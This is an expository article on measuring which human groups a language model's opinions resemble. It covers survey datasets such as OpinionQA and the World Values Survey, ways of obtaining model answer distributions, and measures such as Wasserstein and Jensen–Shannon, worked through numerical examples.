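# Measuring whose opinions a language model resembles: similarity measures and reference populations

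## What it takes to say that a model resembles a group

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and developers train such programs to answer questions. Researchers ask a model questions from public opinion surveys, on topics such as abortion, immigration or trust in government, and compare its replies with the answers people gave. They then report that the model resembles a group, such as Americans, liberals or Western Europeans. Reaching that conclusion takes a series of calculations, and researchers have to make choices at several points.

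Careful studies disagree about which countries a model most resembles. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models' answers to ten questions about values with those of 107 countries and territories. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, and GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues) also examined GPT-3.5, and its answers clustered most closely with those of the United States and Uruguay, according to the summary in *Measuring the Machine* (2026). Both studies used questions from the World Values Survey. The disagreement grows with a different questionnaire. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), GPT-4, when asked in English, was closer to China than to the United States.

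These results could all be free of error. Tao and colleagues turned ten answers into one point on a two-dimensional map of values and measured the straight-line distance from it to each country's point. Luther and Brown took 24 questions from a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, computed six scores from the answers (for individualism, tolerance of uncertainty and so on) and added up the six differences from each country's scores. They compared the models with only two countries, China and the United States. GPT-4's total was 127.75 for China and 191.75 for the United States, so it was closer to China. But it was far from both, since even the smaller total averages about 21 points per score, and Luther and Brown require 20 or less for even a "soft" alignment.

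The choice of questions can also change which group a model appears to resemble, even within one country. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a 2026 paper on Swiss politics, compares models on an abstract voter questionnaire and on 48 real referendums. Models that lean left on the questionnaire cluster around the centre on the referendums, and a model's position on the questionnaire does not predict its direction on the referendums (correlation −0.25).

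### The survey and its respondents

A survey determines both the questions and the people whose answers count as the group's. Five surveys matter most for comparing a model's opinions with a group's.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has run in waves since 1981. Interviewers record each answer as a whole number, often on a scale from 1 to 10. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The European Values Study also began in 1981 and shares many of the WVS's questions, so researchers often merge the two, as Tao and colleagues did. The European Social Survey, a separate programme, has surveyed new random samples in European countries roughly every two years since 2002, on subjects including politics, immigration and welfare.

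The other two are run by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Its American Trends Panel consists of about 10,000 people in the United States, many of whom answer repeatedly. Pew recruits them by writing to a random sample of postal addresses, pays them, and gives tablets to some households without internet access. In its Global Attitudes surveys, Pew asks people in many countries about politics, media, technology and religion.

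Two datasets made these surveys easy to use with models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls and the answers of 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA for comparing countries, with 2,203 questions from the Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS.

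Researchers seldom use a questionnaire unchanged. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept 144 WVS questions and dropped those that presuppose personal experience or have a factual answer. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life", because models tend to refuse personal questions. Luther and Brown changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". Such rewording helps get answers from a model, but it means the model is asked a slightly different question from the one people answered.

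The next step turns individual answers into an answer distribution, the share of the group that chose each option. Santurkar and colleagues write it as

D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q),

where F(h, q) marks the option that respondent h chose on question q, and the weights w(h) add up to one. Weights correct for a lopsided sample. If young adults make up 20% of a population and only 10% of the respondents, each young respondent counts double and each older one about 0.89 times. Durmus and colleagues give a simpler formula for countries, in which every respondent counts the same.

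The people whose answers make up D(q) are the reference population, and a claim of resemblance is meaningless unless it specifies them. *Which Humans* criticizes researchers for describing GPT-3 as scoring like "humans" without saying which ones, although populations differ in morality, social preferences and styles of thinking.

### One question and four groups

This example uses a single question with four ordered options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model M and four groups of people answer it as follows.

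| Option | M | X | Y | Z | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A great deal | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 2. A fair amount | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 3. Not much | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 4. Not at all | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Group X has the same figures as the model, M, but with the first two swapped. Y matches M exactly on options 1 and 3 and differs on the other two. In Z, the first option is the most common choice, and a quarter of the group chose the last option. Nobody in V chose the first option, and the group split almost evenly among the other three.

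Although the shares are complete, they do not determine which group the model resembles. Someone must first decide whether moving an answer from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" is a smaller change than moving it to "not at all", and whether to compare whole distributions or only summaries of them.

### Three ways to obtain the model's distribution

For a group of people, a value of 0.70 for a survey answer means that seven in ten respondents chose it. A model is not a population, so the same value needs a separate definition, and researchers use three.

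The first way is to read the model's probabilities directly. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Santurkar and colleagues labelled the options with letters, recorded each letter's probability as the next token and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. They left refusals out of this distribution and compared them separately. Suppose the four letters in the example receive 0.08, 0.56, 0.12 and 0.04, the refusal option 0.10, and all other text the remaining 0.10. The four letters add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives M. The refusal rate is the refusal option's share of the total for the letters and the refusal option, which is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%.

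Reading the model's answer probabilities directly avoids repeated sampling, but it works only where the developer discloses them, and it covers only the first token of the reply. It can also yield very lopsided distributions. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained on people's ratings of its answers, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, a level of agreement that real groups hardly ever reach.

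The second way is repeated sampling, which means asking the question many times and counting the answers. Libovický treats each complete conversation as one respondent. The method suits any model that returns text, and it lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The results also depend on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws from them. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T). The same model therefore gives different distributions at different temperatures. If it answers with a single token, M at temperature 1 becomes roughly (0.18, 0.47, 0.22, 0.13) at temperature 2, which Luther and Brown used, and roughly (0.05, 0.84, 0.09, 0.02) at 0.7, which Libovický used.

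Many studies take only one answer per prompt. Ten of the 25 that Libovický tabulates do this, using either a single random draw or the reply built by always choosing the likeliest next token. In the example, the second procedure gives "a fair amount" every time, so M becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Libovický tested a small model from the French company Mistral, letting it reason first and comparing its average answers with those of Americans on questions rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference was 0.188 when the model always chose the likeliest token and 0.022 when its answers were sampled. Between pairs of the countries he studied, the same measure runs from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran), so changing the decoding method moved the model from well outside the human range to well inside it.

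The third way is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option, such as 10% for the first and 70% for the second. Liu and colleagues used this method with models up to GPT-5, giving each model five worked examples of the format. The results look stable within this method. When they shuffled the order of the options, each model's new country scores correlated with its old ones at 0.966 or higher.

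Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the methods on a task with a known answer. They told models to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats, would, and measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the group's. GPT-4's error was 0.550 with token probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in one reply (a variant of sampling), and 0.229 when it stated percentages. Giving every option the same share scores 0.363, so the token probabilities did worse than a guess made with no knowledge of the group. Part of the error in the runs of 30 is related to their length, since 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

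Much of GPT-4's error seems to have come from overconfidence. When Meister and colleagues flattened its token probabilities by adjusting the temperature, the error fell to 0.273. The same adjustment barely helped Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

### From distributions to a ranking

With two distributions per question, a researcher computes a distance d between them and averages over the n questions. In the most common form the result is an alignment score,

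A(M, G) = (1/n) · Σ [1 − d(D_M(q), D_G(q)) / d_max(q)],

where d_max(q) is the largest distance possible on question q. A score of 1 means identical distributions throughout. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account; Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores it. Tao and colleagues, like Luther and Brown, work in a different order. They first combine the answers into a few scores per country and then measure one distance.

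The last step is to sort the groups by score and name the highest. Some group always comes first, even if its lead is tiny. Liu and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, a score of 0.8972 with the United States, 0.8948 with Chile, and 0.7855 with Egypt, which is near the bottom of their list. The difference between the top and bottom of the list is much more credible than the order of the first two countries.

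### Default answers, imitation and desirability

In this literature, "alignment" covers three questions. The first is whether a model's answers match a group's when nobody has asked it to represent that group. The second is whether the model can imitate the group when asked. The third is whether the model should match anyone, which is a question of values and cannot be settled by measuring distances between answers.

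Most headline claims are about default match. For example, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people in the two countries. Testing imitation requires a different prompt. Durmus and colleagues put "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before each item, and recent work such as *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country moves the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models towards that country's WVS answers.

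A model that resembles a group by default may not imitate it well when told to, and a model that imitates a group well may not resemble it by default. On the map that Tao and colleagues used, GPT-4o was by default closer to Finland than to any other country, at a distance of 0.20. Telling it to answer as a person born and living in Finland increased that distance to 2.43. The same instruction for Jordan reduced the distance from 4.10 to 0.36. A model can also exaggerate a group's views when imitating it. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer, while about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that option.

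A model's default answers can be hard to separate from its estimates of what people think. Tao and colleagues open their default prompt with "You are an average human being", and Luther and Brown's rewording asks about the average person. A model that follows these instructions well may be estimating what people think. Asking a model to state percentages raises the same doubt. Liu and colleagues chose this method because it had done best in the comparison by Meister and colleagues, but that comparison measured how accurately models described named groups. A model could describe a divided public accurately and still give every user the same answer. Because default answers have no known target against which to check the method, imitation tests are useful for examining a measure but are weak evidence about whom a model resembles unprompted.

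The studies differ on whether it is desirable for a model to resemble a group. Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe and warn against optimising for it, because a closer match may mean reproducing a group's racist views, and no model can agree with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Liu and colleagues take the average human opinion distribution as a hypothetical ideal and call a model "over-aligned" or "under-aligned" with a country relative to it. These two labels depend on that ideal, although the alignment scores can be computed and checked without it.

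## The Wasserstein distance on ordered answers

Suppose everyone in a survey answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", one step away, and another puts all of it on "not at all", three steps away. Measures that compare shares option by option, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the total variation distance, rate the two models as equally far from the public because neither gives the public's answer. Santurkar and colleagues use this case to argue against those two measures. They chose the Wasserstein distance because it increases with the number of steps between answers.

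*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) argues similarly against checking only whether a model's most likely answer matches the public's most common one. If most people answer "somewhat likely", a model that favours "very likely" and one that favours "very unlikely" both fail the check, although the second is much further off.

### Moving answers along the scale

To turn the model's distribution into the group's, some answers have to move to other options. The cost of a move is the share of answers moved times the number of steps. The distance W (in full, the 1-Wasserstein distance) is the lowest total cost that does the job:

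W(D_M, D_G) = min Σ t(i, j) · |i − j|.

Here t(i, j) is the share that moves from option i to option j. For each option, the shares moving out must add up to the model's share, and the shares moving in must add up to the group's share. Both sums include any share that stays at that option.

For options in a row there is a shortcut. Let F(j) be the cumulative share, meaning the share of answers on option j or an earlier one. In the worked example, 80% of the model's answers fall on the first two options and only 40% of group Y's do. At least 40% of the answers must therefore cross from the second option to the third, whatever the plan. The same reasoning applies at every gap between options, and a plan that keeps the answers in their original order never moves more than this minimum. The distance is the sum of the differences,

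W(D_M, D_G) = Σ |F_M(j) − F_G(j)|,

with j running from 1 to N − 1 on a question with N options. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compute it this way for World Values Survey questions. For the four groups in the example it gives the following.

| | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | W from M | 1 − W/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | | |
| Group X | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
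| Group Z | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.767 |
| Group Y | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.733 |
| Group V | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.720 |

X is nearest to the model. Matching it means moving 60% of the model's answers one step, from "a fair amount" to "a great deal". Y is further away because, although matching it means moving only 40% of the answers, each moves two steps, from "a fair amount" to "not at all".

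### The alignment score and OpinionQA

The last column of the table is the score for a single question. With evenly spaced options W can be at most N − 1, which happens when the whole model sits at one end of the scale and the whole group at the other. With that maximum, the alignment score takes the form that Santurkar and colleagues use:

A(M, G) = (1/n) · Σ [1 − W(D_M(q), D_G(q)) / (N_q − 1)].

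*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes the Wasserstein distance as the standard metric in the field. Liu and colleagues adopted it unchanged to compare models with whole countries.

Santurkar and colleagues designed the score for OpinionQA. The dataset's questions come from 15 polls that Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021, most of them on a single subject such as guns, race, privacy or trust in science. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each poll. The researchers lightly edited the questions, rewriting those that referred back to an earlier question and dropping those whose wording depended on an earlier answer. They state a total of 1,498 questions, but their poll-by-poll counts add up to 1,506, which is also the figure Jo (2026) gives for the dataset in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. The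 60 groups come from 12 traits, including age, income, religion and party.

They put the questions to nine models, six from OpenAI and three from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The models ranged in size from 350 million to 178 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All nine are long out of date, but the score is still in use. The models received the options in the survey's order, which Pew also keeps fixed for ordered answers because the order carries meaning.

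### When the distance is only a difference in means

If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the model's average answer is 2.15. The averages for X, Y and V are 1.55, 2.95 and 2.99. They differ from the model's average by 0.60, 0.80 and 0.84, and these differences equal the three Wasserstein distances.

The cumulative shares explain this. The average answer equals N minus the sum of the cumulative shares F(1) to F(N − 1), which for the model is 4 − (0.10 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 2.15. If one distribution lies wholly to one side of the other, its cumulative share is at least as large at every gap, or at least as small at every gap. The differences then all have the same sign, so their absolute values add up to the size of the difference between the two averages. X lies to one side of the model in this sense, and Y and V lie to the other, so for these groups the averages alone give the same distances as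 the full distributions.

Group Z is the exception. Its average is 2.15, the same as the model's, but W is 0.70. Z has more answers than the model at both ends of the scale, so the differences change sign partway along. W is never smaller than the difference in means, and any excess comes from differences in how the answers are spread.

Spread can account for much of a measured distance. Jo started from a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose average distance from the human answers in OpinionQA was 0.22. Picking the best temperature separately for each question cut this to 0.11. Temperature cannot alter which option a model prefers to which, so half the original distance went away while the order of preference stayed the same on every question. (The adjustment used the human answers themselves, so it is a way of taking the distance apart and not a method anyone could use on a new question.)

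### Equal steps

With answers at evenly spaced positions, the Wasserstein distance treats every step between adjacent answers as equally long. Survey data cannot confirm that the steps are equal, because the share of people who chose each option doesn't measure how far apart the options are in meaning. Jo prints an OpinionQA question on education spending whose answers are "a top priority", "an important, but not a top priority", "a lower priority" and "should not be done", which OpinionQA stores at positions 1 to 4. The first three answers concern how urgent the spending is, and the fourth rejects it, so the last step is arguably longer than the others.

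*ChronoCulture* (2026), which compares models with surveys from different periods, gives a formula that leaves room for unequal steps. Each option gets a position a_1, a_2 and so on up to a_N, and each difference in cumulative shares counts in proportion to the gap it spans:

W = Σ |F_M(j) − F_G(j)| · (a_{j+1} − a_j).

The normalised distance is then W divided by the full length of the scale, a_N − a_1. These are the resulting scores for the worked example when one gap at a time is made twice as wide.

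| Positions of the four options | X | Z | Y | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (equal steps) | 0.800 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.720 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 (wider middle gap) | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 (wider first gap) | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.800 | 0.765 |

If we widen the middle gap because "a fair amount" is a favourable answer and "not much" an unfavourable one, the groups stay in the same order and X's lead grows. If we instead double the first gap because "a great deal" is a strong claim, X moves from first place to last. X loses its lead to Y as soon as the first gap is more than a third longer than the other two.

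A single question is a harsh test, since some of these errors should cancel over hundreds of questions. They will not all cancel, because surveys reuse the same few sets of options, and an error in where "a great deal" is placed on the scale recurs in every question that offers it. Rerunning a ranking under two or three plausible spacings takes very little computation, since the models do not have to answer again.

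### "Neither", "not sure" and refusals

Some answers have no obvious place in the order. Pew asks, for example, whether men or women in high office are better at standing up for their beliefs, and lists the options as "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". If the options were numbered as listed, "no difference" would be 3, twice as far from "men are better" as "women are better" is. Santurkar and colleagues correct for this by placing the last option at the mean of the other positions when it is a hedge, such as "neither" or "about the same". "Very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5.

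The correction is sensible, but the divisor does not account for it. Such a question has three options, so N − 1 is 2, while the two furthest positions are only 1 apart. The formula therefore cannot give a score below 0.5 on this question, even if the model always answers "very good" and every person answers "very bad". The nearest group on the question stays the same, because every group's distance shrinks by the same factor. But the question has half the weight it should in the average, and the average is too high. Dividing by the actual length of the scale, as Williams and colleagues and *ChronoCulture* do, fixes this.

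A midpoint also suits some hedges better than others. "No difference" between men and women is an opinion that lies between the other two answers. One OpinionQA question about race offers "always", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never acceptable", followed by "not sure". Placing "not sure" at 2.5 would treat a person with no view as having one between "sometimes" and "rarely".

Refusals are even harder to place on the scale, and Santurkar and colleagues left them out because they saw no clear way to do it. About 1.5% of the human answers were refusals. The rate was 1.8% to 3.8% for the three text-davinci models, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and 13% to 21% for the other six models.

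Leaving refusals out means the alignment score covers only the remaining answers. If a model put 90% of its probability on refusing and divided the other 10% exactly as the public does, it would still score a perfect 1. The refusal rate should therefore appear next to the score.

### Long and short scales

Dividing by N − 1 puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't make the questions comparable. If a model always answers 5 on a ten-point question and everyone in a group answers 6, W is 1 and the score is 1 − 1/9, or 0.889. If the survey had offered only two answers, one covering 1 to 5 and the other 6 to 10, the same opinions would score 0. If the model answered 1 and the group 5, the ten-point version would score 0.556 and the two-point version 1.

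The number of options thus changes the score even when opinions stay the same, and whether the score rises or drops depends on where the opinions lie on the scale. This matters more for the WVS, which has both yes-or-no questions and ten-point scales, than for OpinionQA, where most questions offer two to five answers. An average score of 0.8 on two different questionnaires need not mean the same degree of resemblance.

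Skipping the division creates the opposite problem, because questions with long scales then dominate an average across questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) measures the distance in option positions, so moving everyone by one option gives a distance of 1 on any scale. The distance can reach 9 on a ten-point question but only 1 on a two-point question. The paper also reports the total variation distance, which always lies between 0 and 1.

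### Questions without an order

The answers to some questions have no natural order. If the four options in the worked example were crime, health, schools and roads, as answers to which problem the government should tackle first, a survey could list them in any order. With the original numbering, Y's distance from the model is 0.80 and its score is 0.733. If the last two options swap places, along with their shares, the distance falls to 0.40 and the score rises to 0.867. X's score stays at 0.800, so X now ranks below Y. The opinions are the same under both numberings, so neither score measures resemblance.

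Questions without properly ordered answers are common in OpinionQA. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports that only about 40% of the answer sets have a proper order and describes the others as weakly ordered or purely categorical. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) used 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered choices, about a third of the total. The problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because two options can always be placed on a line, and many three-option questions become ordered once "no difference" is moved to the middle. Still, an average over all 1,498 questions includes some for which the distance has no meaning.

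Recent studies mostly switch to another measure when the answers have no order. Williams and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for the 18 of their 193 WVS questions that are unordered. Total variation, which Meister and colleagues also used, is the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions match. It equals the Wasserstein distance if every two different answers are a distance of 1 apart. Jo uses it for answers to a television quiz, where answers such as "magazines" and "road signs" have no defined distance between them. Yang computes the alignment score with Wasserstein for ordered answers and with the Jensen–Shannon distance for the rest. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also uses both measures to compare the make-up of parties' voters, with Wasserstein for age and income and Jensen–Shannon for gender and education.

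Averaging Wasserstein distances for ordered questions with total variation for unordered ones tends to make the model look worse on topics with many unordered questions. Normalised Wasserstein distance never exceeds total variation, because it weights each share moved by the distance moved, which is at most 1 and usually less. Between the model and X, the Wasserstein distance is 0.20 and total variation is 0.60. An unordered question therefore tends to look like a worse match than an ordered one with the same shares. Reporting the two kinds of question separately avoids this problem.

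Merzlyakova and colleagues also turned each answer option into a statement, such as that men in high office are more honest, and asked models how strongly they agreed. This produces an ordered scale for any question. But Pew's respondents never answered on that scale, so comparing their distribution with the model's requires further assumptions.

### What counts as a small distance

Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object more generally that even when the options have a sensible order, researchers cannot tell from the measure whether a given distance is large. Very high and very low values are easy to interpret, but most values fall in between. The default scores that Santurkar and colleagues list for their models and groups all lie between 0.66 and 0.84.

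Low scores are also less informative than they look, because a divided group guarantees every model a score above 0. For any group, the worst possible model puts all its answers on whichever end of the scale is further from the group's average. For Z, with an average of 2.15, that means always answering "not at all", which gives a distance of 1.85 and a score of 0.383. With X, the lowest possible score is 0.183. A score of 0 is possible only if everyone in the group chooses the same end of the scale.

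Comparing people with people gives a better baseline. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) splits the human respondents into random halves and measures the Wasserstein distance between them. On a questionnaire about belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart, with a reference interval from 0.02 to 0.09. Models were 0.19 from people on average, but the central 95% of values ran from 0.04 to 0.36 across different ways of setting up the models. Some set-ups therefore fell within the reference interval for the human halves, while others were far outside it. On a second questionnaire, about gut feelings towards European Americans and African Americans, the human halves were 0.03 apart and the models were 0.07 from people on average.

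A baseline of this kind matters most for small groups. Distances cannot be negative, so random noise in a small sample tends to raise the measured distance instead of averaging out to zero. A group may therefore look poorly represented partly because few of its members answered the survey. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided the WVS respondents of three countries into 63 types by country, sex, age and education. They point out that finer categories contain fewer people, which can make the human distribution unstable.

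Hong and colleagues prefer a significance test to the distance. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer contentious OpinionQA questions as a member of various groups and tested, for each question, whether the human and model answers could have come from the same distribution. Their main test pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeats this many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. For every group, the difference was significant on at least three quarters of the questions.

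Their second test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, uses the same cumulative shares as the Wasserstein distance but takes the largest single difference instead of the sum. It therefore depends on the order of the options but not on their spacing. In the worked example the largest differences are 0.35 for Z, 0.40 for Y, 0.46 for V and 0.60 for X, so X goes from nearest to furthest.

A significance test, however, shows only whether two distributions differ, whereas a distance measures by how much. With enough answers, almost any two distributions will differ significantly. By Hong and colleagues' formula, the largest difference must exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level with 100 answers on each side, but only about 0.03 with 5,000. A researcher can draw as many answers from a model as the budget allows, so whether a difference is significant depends partly on the budget. The split-half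 comparison is more useful for judging resemblance because it takes the size of the difference into account.

Williams and colleagues accept the Wasserstein distance for single questions but argue that matching a group one question at a time is a weak test. They compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer like ten groups of people. The first was to instruct the model to answer as a member of the group. The second was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on posts from Reddit forums for particular groups. Measured question by question, OpinionGPT improved on the unmodified model more than the instruction did for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then examined which questions' answers rise and fall together from group to group, and correlated that pattern with the one in the WVS. The correlation was 0.090 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for the instruction,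 compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human respondents.

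## Jensen–Shannon divergence and other measures that ignore order

The Wasserstein distance requires answer options with a sensible order, which many survey questions lack. For example, Durmus and colleagues asked their model a question about sex between unmarried adults with the options "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". The last two have no clear place on a line with the first two. For GlobalOpinionQA, they chose the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares shares option by option, so the order of the options doesn't affect the result. It is based on an older measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

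### Kullback–Leibler divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same options, the divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)].

Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares for one option, weighted by P's share. An option with a share of 0 in P adds nothing. In the worked example, the model M and group Y have equal shares for two options, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. "A fair amount" adds 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.30), or 0.856, and "not at all" adds 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.45), or −0.158. The total is 0.697.

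With Y first and the model second, the weights change and the total is 1.060. Y's share of "not at all" is nine times the model's, and that ratio has a weight of 0.05 in the first calculation and 0.45 in the second.

| Group | KL, model first | KL, group first |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.697 | 1.060 |
| Z | 1.020 | 1.137 |
| X | 1.684 | 1.684 |
| V | infinite | 0.920 |

Nobody in group V chose "a great deal", while the model gives that option 10%, so the first calculation divides 0.10 by zero and the divergence is infinite. In the second calculation, that option has a weight of zero and drops out, which makes V the nearest of the four groups. A paper that reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence should say which distribution came first, because the order can change the ranking.

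Zeros are common because a small group may contain nobody who chose a rare option, and a model that answers a question 30 times may never choose it either. One remedy is to replace each zero with a tiny share, but the result then depends on the size of that share. If V's zero becomes 0.001, its divergence with the model as the first argument is 1.09, and V is nearer to the model than X is. If it becomes one in a million, the divergence is 2.08, and V is further away than X. The survey data provide no basis for choosing between the two replacement values.

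### Comparing both sides with their average

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, known as the mixture distribution C:

C(i) = ½ · [P(i) + Q(i)]

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ C) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ C).

Swapping P and Q no longer changes the result. Division by zero cannot occur either, because C gives an option a share of zero only if both sides do. In base 2, an option that one side never uses adds half of the other side's share to the divergence, so "a great deal" adds 0.05 to V's divergence from the model. Merzlyakova and colleagues still add a small constant to both distributions first. Here the constant only prevents the software from taking the logarithm of zero, and it barely affects the result.

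Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an answer comes from the model or from the group, and an observer sees only the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in base 2 is the average amount of information, in bits, that the answer gives about the toss. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common.

For the model and Y, the mixture is (0.10, 0.50, 0.15, 0.25). "A fair amount" adds 0.059 and "not at all" adds 0.133, for a total of 0.192.

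### Divergence or distance, and which logarithm

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Unlike the divergence, it is a distance in the strict mathematical sense, because going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Both are often abbreviated JSD. Their values also depend on the base of the logarithm. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 multiplies every divergence by 0.693 and every distance by 0.833. Here are the results for the nearest and furthest groups in the example.

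| Version | Y | X |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, base 2 | 0.192 | 0.365 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.438 | 0.604 |
| Divergence, natural logarithm | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.365 | 0.503 |

The figure 0.365 appears twice, as the distance to Y in natural logarithms and as the divergence from X in base 2. If two papers each gave a "Jensen–Shannon" value of 0.365 for a different model, readers could not tell whether the two models were equally close to the public. Subtracting from 1 doesn't help, because the score for Y ranges from 0.562 to 0.867 depending on the version.

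The base of the logarithm doesn't affect rankings within a single study, because it rescales every result by the same factor. However, taking the square root of each divergence to get a distance can change a ranking when a researcher averages over several questions. Suppose one group's divergences from the model on two questions are 0.01 and 0.49, and another group's are 0.20 and 0.20. The second group has the lower average divergence, 0.20 compared with 0.25. But the first group's distances are 0.10 and 0.70, which average 0.40, while the second group's are both about 0.45, so the first group is nearer by average distance. The square root shrinks the gap between a large mismatch and a moderate one, so a single large disagreement adds less to the average.

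Durmus and colleagues define their score with the Jensen–Shannon distance, but their definition does not give the base of the logarithm. The score can range from 0 to 1 in base 2, but cannot fall below 0.167 with natural logarithms. Merzlyakova and colleagues state that they use base 2. Yang divides each distance by its largest possible value, so the base does not affect the result.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

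Total variation, already familiar as the share of answers that would have to change, has the formula

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

Total variation distance equals the Wasserstein distance when every pair of different options is treated as 1 apart. The two measures are therefore the same on a question with two options, and the order of the options matters only when there are three or more.

The Hellinger distance is less common in this literature. It multiplies the two shares for each option, takes the square root and adds up the results, which gives 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common:

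H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(P(i) · Q(i))).

The next table compares these measures with the Wasserstein distance, divided by its maximum of 3. The Jensen–Shannon values use base-2 logarithms.

| Group | Jensen–Shannon distance | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.438 | 0.40 | 0.376 | 0.267 |
| V | 0.452 | 0.46 | 0.402 | 0.280 |
| Z | 0.499 | 0.55 | 0.424 | 0.233 |
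| X | 0.604 | 0.60 | 0.520 | 0.200 |

The three measures that ignore order all rank the groups Y, V, Z, X, whereas the Wasserstein distance ranks X first. It does so because the 60% of answers that must move for X go only one step each, while the 40% that must move for Y go two. If every move counts equally regardless of its length, Y is nearer because fewer answers must move.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is more sensitive than total variation to differences between small shares. The model and Y differ by 40 percentage points on both "a fair amount" (70% against 30%) and "not at all" (5% against 45%). Both gaps add the same amount to total variation, but the second adds more than twice as much to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a group answers unanimously and the model puts 1% on another option, total variation is 0.01, while the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.071. A one-point difference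 between 50% and 51% gives a Jensen–Shannon distance of less than 0.01. Merzlyakova and colleagues warn that this sensitivity to rare answers may make the measure overstate differences.

### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions for GlobalOpinionQA, 2,556 in all, because a program can score the answers without interpreting free text. For each question and country, the dataset gives the share of respondents who chose each option. This treats a country as one distribution and hides the divisions among its people. The researchers computed a country's distribution only for questions that someone there had answered, so two countries' scores can be based on different sets of questions.

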